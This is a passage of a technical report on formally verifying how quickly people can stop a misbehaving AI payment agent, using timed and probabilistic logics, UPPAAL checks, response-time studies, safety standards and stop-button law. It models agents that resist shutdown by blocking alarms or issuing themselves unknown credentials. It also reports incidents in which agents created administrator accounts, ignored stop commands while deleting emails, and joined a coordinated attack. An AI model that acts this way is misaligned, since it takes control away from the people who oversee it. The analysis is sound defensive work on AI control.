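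For players without recall, model checking in this logic is PSPACE-complete, as it is for TCTL. The procedure guesses a strategy, deletes the transitions that the strategy rules out, and runs a TCTL model checker on what remains. With perfect recall the problem is undecidable, even for players who see everything. If an operator should respond differently to a second alarm, the modeller therefore has to add locations to the model that record whether the first has occurred.

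Unlike Jensen and colleagues' strategies, these ignore clock values, so they determine which action the person takes but not when. The person can choose to issue the stop, but the delay may still be anything from 20 to 90 s, so the guaranteed deadline for the payment example is 118 s. To reduce it to 48 s, the modeller would have to lower the person's limit from 90 s to 20 s. A "strategic" deadline is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the strategy controls timing.

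### Guarantees with a probability

The payment model assumes that a poll always detects misbehaviour. If each poll instead missed it with probability 0.1, independently of the others, no deadline would be certain. A halt would still come within 118 s with probability at least 0.9, and within 128 s, which allows for a second poll, with probability at least 0.99. *Probabilistic Timed ATL* (Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2025) provides a logic for such statements, in which the second bound is written ⟨⟨human⟩⟩≥0.99 F≤128 halted.

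The paper's example is a voter who wants to vote freely within 8 time units, with probability at least 0.8. Voting at a polling station is safest, with a 0.99 chance of avoiding coercion, but is possible only from time 10. Voting online can be early enough but succeeds with probability only 0.6. Voting by post meets both conditions, with probability 0.9. An overseer choosing between a quick automatic check and a slower, more reliable review faces the same trade-off.

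The prototype combines two existing tools. IMITATOR finds the strategies that can meet the time limit, and PRISM calculates their probabilities. Checking a model with one voter and one candidate took 1.2 s, while five voters and two candidates took about an hour. With six voters and two candidates, the computer ran out of memory.

After fixing the voter's strategy, the prototype uses PRISM to compute the highest probability of success over all the choices that remain open. If those choices belong to an agent that may resist, this step would need to compute the lowest probability instead before an overseer could use the method for a stop.

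*Towards Probabilistic Strategic Timed CTL* (Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to strategies that make random choices. These could describe surprise inspections, which an agent can't avoid by learning a timetable. In the paper's test, a controller has to let two particular trains through a tunnel in time with a probability of at least 0.8, which is possible only with random choices. The check took about eight minutes with four trains and a limit of 100 time units, and ran out of memory with five trains.

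### The moves the modeller gave the AI

⟨⟨human⟩⟩ covers everything the other players can do in the model, but the payment agent can only start to misbehave and request payments. It can't argue with the person, flood the monitor with false alarms or obtain new credentials, so the 48 s guarantee assumes an agent that can't resist being stopped.

Adding a single edge to the model can remove the guarantee. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent created an administrator account inside OpenAI's systems. Suppose the payment agent can similarly issue itself a second set of credentials that the stop service doesn't know about. The possibility formula remains true from 31 s, because the agent may never use them. But the person can no longer force a halt within any time bound, because the agent may use them to keep making payments. The query reveals this weakness only if someone has thought of it and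 added the edge. Any claim that people can force a stop should therefore come with a list of the moves the model allows the AI.

### Blocking the stop

An agent might also interfere with the intervention chain by suppressing an alarm or cutting a connection. In TATL, the modeller must add each of these as a move. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (Cortes, Leneutre and colleagues, 2025) describes blocking more compactly. Each transition has a numerical weight. At every step, one player temporarily disables some of the transitions out of the current state, with a total weight of at most n, but never all of them. The other player takes one of the remaining transitions, and the disabled ones become available again. The formula ⟨↓n⟩φ means that the blocking player can make φ true on every remaining path. With n = 0 the logic reduces to TCTL, and model checking is PSPACE-complete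 for any n.

Jamroga and colleagues proved in 2025 that model checking for continuous-time TATL is PSPACE-complete for players with imperfect information and no recall. Cortes and colleagues describe the problem as undecidable, citing Arias and colleagues, but that result concerns a larger logic, TATL*.

In the case study, the blocker is the defender of a computer network, who can briefly reconfigure parts of it to block an attacker's next step. One goal is that if the attacker gains full control of a certain server, the defender learns the attacker's identity within 3 time units. The smallest budget that achieves this is 3.

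For a shutdown, the roles can be reversed so that the agent does the blocking. The formula j.⟨↓n⟩G(j ≤ t → ¬halted), where j is a formula clock, means that an agent with budget n can keep the system running for longer than t. The smallest n for which the formula is true shows how much interference the stop can withstand. If the formula is false, the agent can't rule out a halt within t, but the halt isn't certain.

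Suppose that blocking the alarm takes 2 units of the agent's budget and blocking any later step takes 5. The modeller first has to drop the monitor's 5 s limit, or a blocked alarm would stop time in the model. A budget of 2 then keeps the agent running forever, because the budget renews at every step. Backups make a stop harder to block only if they are available together. If a second alarm sounds through another channel at the same time and also takes 2 units to block, the agent needs a budget of 4. If the second alarm starts only after the first has failed, a budget of 2 is still enough, because the agent can block them one after the other.

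The logic assumes that the blocker always knows the current state and that its blocks never fail. These assumptions are cautious when the blocker is an agent resisting a stop, but optimistic when it is a defender. Blocking only removes transitions, so the logic doesn't cover an agent that creates new ones, for example with the second set of credentials. Cortes and colleagues' prototype has so far handled only artificial models with up to 30 locations, each in less than 50 milliseconds.

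## Deadlines that hold only because of the model's assumptions

A verified deadline can depend on a modelling mistake, as when deleting the `stop!` edge stopped time before the observer's clock could pass 118. It can also depend on a number the modeller chose, such as the 90 s limit on how long the person on duty takes to respond.

### A model in which time stops

Suppose a modeller deletes the stop service's only exit from Revoking, the edge that sends `revoke!`, but keeps the invariant s ≤ 5. The model runs as usual until the person issues the stop. Five seconds later, the invariant prevents time from advancing, and the stop service cannot leave Revoking. The agent may send one more payment if it is due at that instant. After that, nothing can happen, and the agent still has its credentials.

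By then the observer's clock z has reached at most 10 + 5 + 90 + 5 = 110. The query `A[] (Observer.Waiting imply z <= 118)` is true, and `sup{Observer.Waiting}: z` returns 110. Deleting the revocation seems to have made the shutdown 8 s faster.

A timelock is a state from which no run lets time advance forever. Gómez (2006), in *Verification of Real-Time Systems*, distinguishes time-actionlocks, where neither time nor any action can proceed, from Zeno-timelocks, where actions continue but time cannot pass a certain point. A state can be a timelock well before time stops. In the broken model, every state after onset is a timelock, because at most 110 s remain on any run. The initial state is not a timelock, because the agent may behave normally forever.

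An ordinary deadlock in one component is less serious than a timelock, because a component with nothing left to do can still let time pass while the others carry on. Bowman and Gomez (2006) point out in *How to stop time stopping* that a timelock in one component stops them all, since all components share the passage of time. No real system can stop time, so a bad state that the model never reaches because of a timelock may still occur in the implementation. Timelocks do arise in practice. Bowman and colleagues had earlier found several by hand in a model of a protocol for synchronising sound and video.

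A similar mistake shortens the deadline without causing a timelock. If the modeller forgets the payment system's edge for refusing requests in Settling, time cannot advance past the agent's next request until the payment system moves to Halted, which it can still do. The payment system therefore always halts within 2 s of the revocation, and `sup` returns 112. Because time can then continue, all the deadline queries pass, including leads-to. The query `bounds{Payment.Settling}: p` reveals the fault by returning 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 8. Comparing the returned range with the intended one is worthwhile for every delay in the model.

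### How UPPAAL and TCTL treat stuck runs

`bad --> Payment.Halted` is false on the model without the `revoke!` edge, as it was without the `stop!` edge, because the run that gets stuck counts as complete in UPPAAL's semantics and never reaches `Payment.Halted`.

In TCTL, the result is different because the quantifiers A and E cover only time-divergent paths, on which time grows without limit, as Finkbeiner explains in *Verification*, a lecture on timed model checking. In the broken model, the agent never misbehaves on these paths. The formula AG(misbehaving → AF≤118 halted) is therefore vacuously true, because its condition never arises. It would also be true with a deadline of 0 s, and so would the possibility formula AG(misbehaving → EF≤t halted).

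In TCTL, checking that misbehaviour can occur exposes this fault, because `EF misbehaving` is false. The corresponding UPPAAL check, `E<> Observer.Waiting`, misses the fault because a finite run up to the start of the misbehaviour is enough to make it true.

### Infinitely many payments in no time

A Zeno run contains infinitely many actions in a finite time. The payment model has no such runs, because the agent waits exactly 2 s between requests. But a cautious modeller may delete the guard a = 2, to avoid assuming anything about how fast the agent can act, and keep the invariant a ≤ 2. The agent can then send each request anywhere from 0 to 2 s after the last one. In one run, it starts to misbehave and sends infinitely many requests without any time passing, so the monitor's next poll never happens.

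The leads-to query fails on this run, although no real agent could produce it. The observer query still passes, this time correctly, because no run takes z above 118 before the halt. Gómez gives a similar example, an experiment that counts how often someone can press a button in ten seconds. The model sets no limit on pressing speed, so it includes a run in which infinitely many presses occur before the ten seconds are up. The query that the button is eventually disabled fails only because the model allows this.

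Zeno runs alone do not hide any reachable state, because time can still pass on other runs, and TCTL excludes them. A model is most misleading when it combines both mistakes, giving the stop service no exit and the agent no minimum gap between requests. Time then stops at most 110 s after onset, but the agent can keep making payments. Because an action is always available, even UPPAAL's deadlock query does not detect the problem.

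The table compares the four models. The last query uses an additional clock t.

| Query or formula | Original | Exit deleted | No minimum gap | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `A[] (Observer.Waiting imply z <= 118)` | true | true | true | true |
| AG(misbehaving → AF≤118 halted) in TCTL | true | vacuously true | true | vacuously true |
| `bad --> Payment.Halted` | true | false | false | false |
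| `A[] not deadlock` | true | false | true | true |
| `t==0 --> t==1` | true | false | false | false |

### Checking that time can always advance

The test automaton has a clock t, a single location with the invariant t ≤ 1, and a loop that resets t when it reaches 1. The query `t==0 --> t==1` is true only if time keeps advancing on every run. If the query fails, a trace that gets stuck indicates a timelock, and one that repeats actions without delay indicates a Zeno run.

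A more exact test for timelocks alone is to check whether, from every reachable state, at least one path lets another time unit pass. Kronos could do this, and UPPAAL's separate build for timed ATL should be able to as well, since it accepts nested formulas.

The leads-to test can be slow because UPPAAL has to explore the whole state space to confirm it. In *Efficient Detection of Zeno Runs in Timed Automata*, Gómez and Bowman (2007) inspect the loops in the automata without running the model. They build on Stavros Tripakis's condition that every loop must reset a clock and contain a guard requiring that clock to have reached at least 1, so that each pass through the loop takes at least one time unit.

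In the payment example, the agent's loops meet this condition with a = 2 and the monitor's with m = 10. The payment system's loops for receiving requests have no clock, so they don't meet it. Gómez and Bowman's refined version of the condition still accepts the model, because those loops can run only when the agent's loops do. Once Zeno runs are ruled out, every timelock shows up as a deadlock, so `A[] not deadlock` completes the check.

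For a model of eight trains sharing a bridge, inspecting the loops took about 1 s, while the leads-to test took 1,496 s. For a protocol that lets computers share a network cable, the inspection took 1 s and the leads-to test 5,204 s. But the inspection can be inconclusive. In a protocol that keeps six processes from using a resource at the same time, it flagged one loop, which turned out to be harmless. The leads-to test ran out of time on the full model and took 3,665 s on a version reduced to that loop.

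Timed automata with deadlines, another notation Gómez describes, prevent time-actionlocks. They attach urgency to edges instead of locations, and an edge can be urgent only when the automaton can take it. Deleting the `revoke!` edge would also delete its 5 s limit, so the stop service would wait forever, z would pass 118, and the observer query would fail, as it should. UPPAAL does not support this notation.

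### The 90 seconds are an input

A model can pass all of these checks and still contain a false number. If the limit on the person's response time is H seconds instead of 90, the verified deadline is H + 28 seconds. UPPAAL would confirm a deadline of 58 s for H = 30, just as it confirms 118 s for H = 90, but neither result is evidence of how fast anyone responds.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people take to judge an AI agent's work. Twelve employees of a large technology firm reviewed finished runs of a web-browsing agent. Half the runs had produced a wrong answer, and participants had a soft limit of five minutes per run. Those who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 s on average with the agent's standard display and 230 s with a redesigned one.

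If the person on duty needed 271 s to understand an alarm, the deadline would be 299 s, and it would be longer if calculated from a maximum instead of an average. The comparison is loose because participants had no alarm to respond to and no damage to prevent, and many repeated the agent's task to check it. A company could avoid much of the delay by telling staff to stop the agent first and investigate afterwards, though this would cause more needless stops.

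People can also misjudge what they see, however quickly they respond. Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the standard display and 77% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much with twelve people. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one. In the payment example, someone who made this mistake would read the alarm, decide that nothing was wrong and never issue the stop.

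Users also differ in how they watch an agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) distinguishes four patterns: takeover, hands-on, hands-off and collaborative. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. A limit measured on attentive volunteers may not hold for users who are doing other work.

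A quick response may also fail to reach the agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed 695 publicly reported incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect; 54 of these involved highly autonomous agents. In another 42, an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed.

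In one reported incident, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent delete her emails. She repeatedly sent stop commands from a phone, but they did not work. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. In the model, h would have to run until the command that worked, so it would include the time she took to reach the computer. A latency estimate can leave out such delays, though reported incidents cannot show how often they occur.

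### Twenty minutes beside a stop button

An escalator has one of the simplest stop controls in public use, a marked button that anyone may press, and the danger is easy to see. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

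The case is unusual. Perez also cites a study of public conflicts in which at least one bystander intervened nine times out of ten. Twenty minutes is not an estimate of how long the person who watches the payment agent would take, because the riders, unlike that person, had no assigned duty to respond. But in a timed model of the escalator, "someone presses the button within 90 s" would have looked like a safe assumption. A stop was possible the whole time, yet the delay was more than thirteen times that long.

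### When one alarm in twenty goes unnoticed

Suppose that the person misses one alarm in twenty and never responds to it, and that the monitor does not repeat it. Then no t satisfies the inevitability formula. But the person responds to the other 95% of alarms within 90 s, so the system halts within 118 s of onset with probability at least 0.95. The probability is exactly 0.95 when onset comes just after a poll, which is the worst case for polling.

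Alur, Courcoubetis and Dill (1991), in *Model-Checking for Probabilistic Real-Time Systems*, extended TCTL model checking to systems with random delays, for example a response time spread evenly between 2 and 4 s. Probabilistic timed CTL replaces "on every path" with a minimum probability:

AG(onset → P≥0.95[F≤118 halted])

Here "onset" marks only the moment misbehaviour begins. The formula would be false with "misbehaving" in its place, because it would also apply after the person has missed the alarm, when the probability of a halt is zero.

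A modeller can leave the delays as ranges and give probabilities only for the missed alarms. The result is a lowest and a highest probability, depending on where the delays fall within their ranges. Alternatively, the modeller can assign a distribution to each delay. The table assumes that the agent starts to misbehave just after a poll. Its middle column treats every delay as uniformly distributed, so a response after 25 s is as likely as one after 85 s.

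| Deadline | Lowest probability | With uniform delays | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 0 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| 90 s | 0 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 118 s | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The distributions don't affect the result at 118 s, because every noticed alarm leads to a halt by then, but they determine the result at 60 s. The figure of 0.28 is only as reliable as the assumption that people's response times are uniformly distributed, and few real response times are.

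Repeating the alarm helps only if the cause of a missed alarm can change before the next one sounds. If a second alarm sounds 90 s after the first and the person misses each one independently, the probability of a halt within 208 s is 0.9975. But if half of the missed alarms occur because the person has gone home, the probability stays below 0.975 no matter how many times the alarm sounds.

### What confidence the estimate carries

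UPPAAL can estimate such probabilities by simulating random runs and counting how many satisfy a property. If the model starts at the onset, the query is `Pr[<=118](<> Payment.Halted)`. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* explains that the result is a confidence interval. The user sets its width and α, the probability that the interval does not contain the true value. UPPAAL can also test whether the probability exceeds a given threshold, which usually takes fewer runs.

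Estimating a probability of 0.95 to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 runs, by the usual approximation. Estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes about 180,000. Rare failures are hard to measure this way. If 3,000 runs produce no failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one run in a thousand fails.

This confidence applies only to the model, and the company's actual rate of missed alarms may differ. Suppose that "one in twenty" comes from 100 drills in which staff missed five alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate then runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the probability of a timely halt could be anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.98. The company can narrow that range by running more drills, but not by running more simulations. To claim with 95% confidence that staff respond in time to at least 95% of alarms, it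 needs 59 drills with no late responses, or 299 to claim the same for at least 99% of alarms. The drills also have to resemble real incidents, since staff who expect a test may respond faster than usual.

Adding randomness to a model can also limit the other queries. In *MITL queries in UPPAAL SMC*, a 2024 post to UPPAAL's mailing list, Raghav G reported that leads-to and `sup` queries do not work in a model that uses `random()`. A separate version of the model without random functions avoids this problem and can still be used to compute the hard bound for comparison.

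### Hard bounds or probabilities

The best argument for hard bounds is that a misbehaving agent need not act at random. It could begin just after a poll, or wait until the person on duty is busiest. The 118 s bound covers every moment at which misbehaviour could begin, but probabilities estimated from ordinary incidents do not account for an agent that chooses when to act. A probabilistic model can account for this if the modeller leaves the agent's choices open and computes the lowest probability of meeting the deadline over all of them, but a simulation that draws the agent's timing at random does not.

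A 0.95 probability of halting the agent in time may also sound safer than it is. If the agent misbehaves twenty times and the person misses alarms independently, the chance that every halt comes in time is only 36%, and nothing limits the damage when a halt comes late.

The argument for using probabilities is that a hard bound on a person's response time is almost never true. A proof that assumes "the person always responds within 90 s" does not apply to an incident in which the person is asleep. Without that assumption, the inevitability formula fails for every t, whether staff miss one alarm in twenty or one in a million, and only probabilities distinguish these two very different systems.

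For the payment agent, the more convincing design describes the agent and the machines with ranges and the person with a probability. With the automatic 90 s timer described earlier, the 118 s bound holds even when the person misses the alarm, and the company can test the timer thousands of times. The 0.95 is then how often the person acts before the timer does.

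## Choosing the bound from the speed of the AI's actions

The payment system can meet a 118 s deadline, but whether that is soon enough depends on how much damage the agent can do before it halts. Engineers who protect chemical plants and vehicles face the same problem, and their standards have them work backwards from the harm to the deadline.

### Time to harm

When a cooling pump fails, the pressure in a reactor takes some time to reach a dangerous level, and the plant's safety system has to act before then. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, drawing on the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, defines this period as the time from the failure to the hazardous event if the safety function does nothing. It adds that the safety system should respond quickly enough even in the worst case. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, similarly defines the fault-tolerant time interval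 as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The vehicle must detect the fault and react to it within that time.

For an AI agent, the longest time from onset to halt must likewise be shorter than the shortest time to harm, with some margin.

Suppose the company can tolerate 12 bad payments but not 13. If the agent sends the first one at onset and another every 2 s, it sends the 13th after 24 s. That payment may take another 8 s to complete, so the money may not leave until 32 s. But if nobody can recall an accepted payment, the limit for revocation is still 24 s. A second version of the definition, which Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes from part 4 of IEC 61508, handles this case better because its period ends when the protective action has to be complete, which may be before the hazardous event.

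Detection uses up part of the available time. The refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides process safety time into the time before the plant reaches the point that triggers the safety function and the time left for the function to act. In the payment example, the alarm can come 15 s after onset, which leaves 9 s. Revocation can take 5 s, so the person would have to decide in less than 4 s, but in the model nobody responds in under 20 s.

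In its *Functional Safety Podcast*, the consultancy Kenexis says process safety time is only partly helpful for setting equipment response times, and proposes a separate "maximum equipment response time". The stop service needs a similar maximum because its supplier cannot control how long the monitor and the person take.

The margin is a matter of judgement. A common rule of thumb in the process industry is that the safety function should take no more than half of the process safety time. For the payment agent, that would mean revoking the credentials within 12 s of onset.

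The reasoning carries over to software agents, but their time to harm is less stable. Physics determines how fast a reactor heats up, and the rate changes only if someone alters the plant. An agent can speed up overnight because a supplier has updated the model, and the rate of payments doubles if the company starts a second copy. If a single action can do intolerable damage, such as deleting the only copy of a customer database, the time to harm may be zero and no stop is fast enough. Unlike a reactor, a misbehaving agent might also choose the most damaging way to fail, so the company should calculate the time to harm from the worst sequence of actions that the agent's permissions allow.

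### From seconds to actions

If an agent acts once every d seconds, it can start at most ⌊L/d⌋ + 1 actions in a period of L seconds. The brackets mean rounding down, and the extra 1 counts an action at the start. The credentials are revoked at most 110 s after onset, so with d = 2 the agent can make up to 56 bad payments. To allow no more than 12 bad payments, L must be less than 12 × 2 = 24 s.

Faster machines alone cannot meet the limit. Even if the monitor detected misbehaviour and the stop service revoked credentials instantly, the person's 90 s response would allow 46 bad payments. Training the person to respond faster helps more, but not enough. With the original machines and a person who always responds after exactly 20 s, the credentials are revoked within 40 s, which allows 21 bad payments. Only instant machines combined with a 20 s response would meet the limit, allowing 11.

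A refund of €20 and an invoice for €200,000 each count as one payment. If the payment system caps each payment at €500, the 56 payments can cost at most €28,000, and the company can compare that figure with what it is prepared to lose. Without a cap, the number of payments is a poor guide to the damage.

### How fast agents act

The 2 s interval is an assumption, but measurements suggest it is realistic. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested how well language models follow safety rules when controlling a humanoid robot. In the main experiment, four models each received typed commands and simulated sensor readings, in 40 sessions of 100 commands. One rule required the robot to stop moving when its camera disconnected, and the benchmark allowed 500 ms for this. The table gives the models' median time per command, with the full conversation history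 and with a shortened one.

| Model | Full history | Shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (cloud) | 5.9 s | 4.5 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (cloud) | 4.9 s | 4.5 s |
| GPT-4o-mini (cloud) | 4.4 s | 3.7 s |
| qwen3:8b (local) | 1.26 s | 1.81 s |

The cloud models took about 7 to 12 times as long as the 500 ms window, and the local model took at least 2.5 times as long. Bajrami and colleagues call even the fastest model an order of magnitude too slow. That is true only of the cloud models, but none of the four came close to meeting the limit. They conclude that deterministic monitors, which are ordinary programs that apply a fixed rule, should handle time-critical rules. A language model should make only decisions that can wait for a turn of conversation.

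The figures also give a rough pace for an agent's actions. A model had to query three sensors and then move the robot to handle a movement command correctly, so the cloud models averaged about one tool call per second. All four models are small and fairly old for late 2026, and stronger models may think for longer between actions. In the conveyor belt session with UPPAAL described earlier, Claude made a tool call about every 17 s, including the time the user took.

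An agent's pace can also change without any change to the model. An earlier run with Claude did not use prompt caching, which lets the provider reuse its work on unchanged parts of the input. The median time per command in that run was 48.3 s, compared with 4.9 s with caching. If someone based a deadline on the first figure and later switched on caching to save money, the deadline would be about ten times too long because the agent would be about ten times as fast.

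The number of agents matters as much as the speed of each one. According to Perez, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in the July incident, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. If 700 agents each act once every 5 s, together they take 140 actions per second.

### Remedies when people are too slow

Since the person cannot respond in 4 s, the company has to change something else. The table compares several options for the payment example.

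| Change | Onset to revocation, at most | Bad payments, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 s | 56 |
| Limit the agent to one payment every 10 s | 110 s | 12 |
| Suspend the agent automatically at the alarm | 20 s | 11 |
| Suspend it automatically and poll every 2 s | 12 s | 7 |
| Hold every payment for two minutes | 110 s | 0 completed |

**Slowing the agent.** At one payment every 10 s, the 13th bad payment would come 120 s after onset, 10 s after the latest possible revocation. The person's job does not change, but the agent's capacity falls from 1,800 payments per hour to 360. The payment system has to enforce the limit, since a misbehaving agent could ignore a limit in its own code. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) is a precedent from finance that deals with order throttling at trading venues, including limits on the number of orders per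 second.

**Pausing at the alarm.** The alarm goes straight to the stop service, which suspends the credentials within 5 s. The person then reviews the case and decides whether to restore them. The person may still take 90 s, but a slow response now only delays legitimate payments. The longest time from onset to suspension is 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 s, which leaves a margin of only 4 s. Polling every 2 s reduces the total to 12 s, half of the time to harm.

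A pause depends heavily on the monitor. If one poll misses the misbehaviour, an agent that pays every 2 s makes five more bad payments, for a total of 16. The slowed agent makes one more, for a total of 13. Both totals exceed the limit, but slowing the agent reduces the harm from each missed detection. The company can also combine a pause with slowing the agent.

**Approval in advance.** For actions that nobody can reverse, it is safest to ask for approval first, because a slow answer then delays the action instead of prolonging the damage. A reviewer who takes 20 to 90 s per payment can handle 40 to 180 an hour, so checking all 1,800 payments an hour would take 10 to 45 people. If only the riskiest 2% need approval, one person can handle the resulting 36 an hour. Reviewers also make mistakes, as the study of web-browsing agents showed, so approval limits bad payments to those that a reviewer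 wrongly lets through.

**Holding payments.** The payment system could wait two minutes before carrying out each request, and cancel all pending requests when the credentials are revoked. The first bad payment could go out no earlier than 120 s after onset, and the revocation comes by 110 s, so none would go through. This works only for effects that can be delayed, and only if the person responds within 90 s. Similarly, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. This "kill functionality" cannot cancel orders that the market has already executed.

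### Putting the limit on actions into the formula

A model checker can test the limit of 12 payments directly. The modeller adds a whole-number variable n to the UPPAAL model and increases it each time the payment system accepts a request after onset:

```
int[0,13] n = 0;
n = (bad && n < 13) ? n + 1 : n
```

The first line is a declaration and the second is the update on the edge from Open to Open. The counter stops at 13 because higher values would not change the answer. The query is then:

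```
A[] n <= 12
```

In CTL notation this is AG(n ≤ 12). The formula contains no time bound, but the clocks still determine how many payments the agent can make before the revocation. The formula is false for the original model and true for the version with an automatic pause.

Suppose an update makes the agent ten times as fast, so that it pays every 0.2 s. The original system can then make 551 bad payments, yet it still passes the 118 s query because no step in the intervention chain has become slower. The version with the automatic pause can make 101 and now fails the query for n. Only the count shows that the speed-up has broken the design. A limit in seconds can also be needlessly strict. If an agent pays one bill an hour, the 13th bad payment comes 12 hours after onset, which gives a person plenty of time to respond.

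The query can reveal the problem only if someone measures the new speed and updates the model. A counter in the real payment system would enforce the limit at any speed, even if the monitor misses everything, by refusing every payment after the 12th until a person has reviewed the earlier ones. But it can't read the model's variable `bad`, so it has to count legitimate payments too, and at the normal pace the agent would reach the limit in 24 s. A counter is therefore more practical for a small class of risky actions, such as payments to new recipients.

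The trading rules require a counter of this kind. After a set number of repeated executions of a trading strategy, the system must be disabled automatically until a designated staff member re-enables it. The same rules also require maximum order values and volumes. With a limit only on the number of payments, an agent could make larger ones.

Bajrami and colleagues capped each command in their robot benchmark at 20 tool calls after an early run in which Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its reply, leaving the robot unresponsive. In that run, the camera was off, a person was nearby and the command was worded to provoke a violation. Two later Gemini sessions accounted for most of the 21 times the cap took effect. The repeated calls did not break any safety rule, so a monitor that checked only for forbidden actions would have let them continue.

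### Treating the numbers as unknowns

So far the modeller has chosen each number and the tool has checked whether the property holds. In a parametric timed automaton, guards and invariants can compare clocks with unknown constants, called parameters, and the task is to find the parameter values for which the property holds. Alur, Henzinger and Vardi introduced these automata in 1993 to derive requirements such as "the message arrives within the time that two program steps take", which stay valid when the program speeds up.

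For the payment example, let P be the polling interval, H the person's time limit and t the deadline for the last effect. The steps add up to P + 5 + H + 5 + 8, so the deadline holds when

P + H + 18 ≤ t.

If d is the time between payments, the agent makes at most 12 bad ones when

P + H + 10 < 12d.

With P = 10 and H = 90, d must be greater than about 9.2 s, so an interval of 10 s is close to the shortest that works. By the same inequality, giving the person 10 more seconds requires the poll to come 10 s sooner or the interval between payments to be about 0.8 s longer.

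A designer can find the inequalities by hand in this small example, but no algorithm can find them in every case. Alur, Henzinger and Vardi proved that it is undecidable whether some choice of parameters lets a parametric timed automaton reach a given location. The problem is already undecidable when the automaton compares three clocks with parameters, but it is decidable when the automaton compares only one.

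The simplest case, in which t appears only in the formula and the automaton's numbers are fixed, is decidable. Bruyère, Dall'Olio and Raskin gave an algorithm in 2003 for a version of TCTL with such unknown bounds, and UPPAAL's `sup` query finds the bound for the payment deadline. Undecidability becomes a problem when the unknown is in the system itself, such as the person's response time or the agent's speed.

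In 2002, Hune, Romijn and colleagues showed that reachability becomes decidable if each parameter serves only as an upper bound or only as a lower bound throughout the automaton. The algorithm sets upper-bound parameters to infinity and lower-bound parameters to zero, which allows as much behaviour as possible. If the bad state is unreachable with these settings, it is unreachable for all values. H meets the condition because it occurs only in h ≤ H. The payment interval d does not, because the agent's invariant a ≤ d uses it as an upper bound and the guard a = d also uses it as a lower bound. Even for automata that meet the condition, no algorithm can always describe the full set of safe values.

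IMITATOR, a free tool developed by André and others, searches for the safe values anyway. It takes a network of parametric timed automata and a property, explores the reachable states, and returns the result as inequalities between the parameters. The search may never end. If H is unknown, for example, the agent can make any number of payments before the person responds, and each number leads to new states. The modeller can prevent this by setting an upper limit on H, such as 600 s. Counting actions can also help, because the search can stop at the 13th bad payment.

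If the user ends the search early, IMITATOR may not yet have found all the values that lead to the bad state, so some of the remaining values may be unsafe.

A finished search can also give a misleading result if the model contains a timelock. With P = 10 and d = 2, IMITATOR should report that the limit of 12 payments holds for every H below 9. But the guard h ≥ 20 prevents the person from responding that early, so nobody stops the agent, and the limit holds only because time in the model stops before the 13th payment. Once the modeller adds the condition H ≥ 20, no safe value remains, which is correct.

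### What the law says about stopping in time

The EU AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for a stop. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article sets no time limit and requires this ability only "as appropriate and proportionate".

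The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU announced a delay (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets the date at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that form part of regulated products.

The EU AI Act's oversight rules may never apply to the payment agent. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) classify common types of agent by what they do. In their classification, an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments is not high-risk for that reason alone, though it would be if it assessed people's creditworthiness. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) also find that many agents are not necessarily high-risk, and they consider the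 Act's oversight rules poorly suited to systems built to work largely without people.

In the United States, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill, which has not become law, would cover developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These developers would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after a serious incident.

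The bill's phrase "as soon as practicable" applies to three duties that follow such an order: preserving the model and its records, notifying users, and confirming that the developer has carried out the order. A developer can't confirm a stop before making it, so the phrase implies some urgency, but the bill sets no time limit for the stop itself. It does give developers 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 15 days to report an incident. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million per day.

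The order may also come late, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. One type of incident is unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, so an order responding to it would come after the harm. Other types, such as an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown, can occur before any damage. Under the bill, the Secretary would also consider milder measures, such as slowing a model's output, which would lengthen the time to harm rather than shorten the response.

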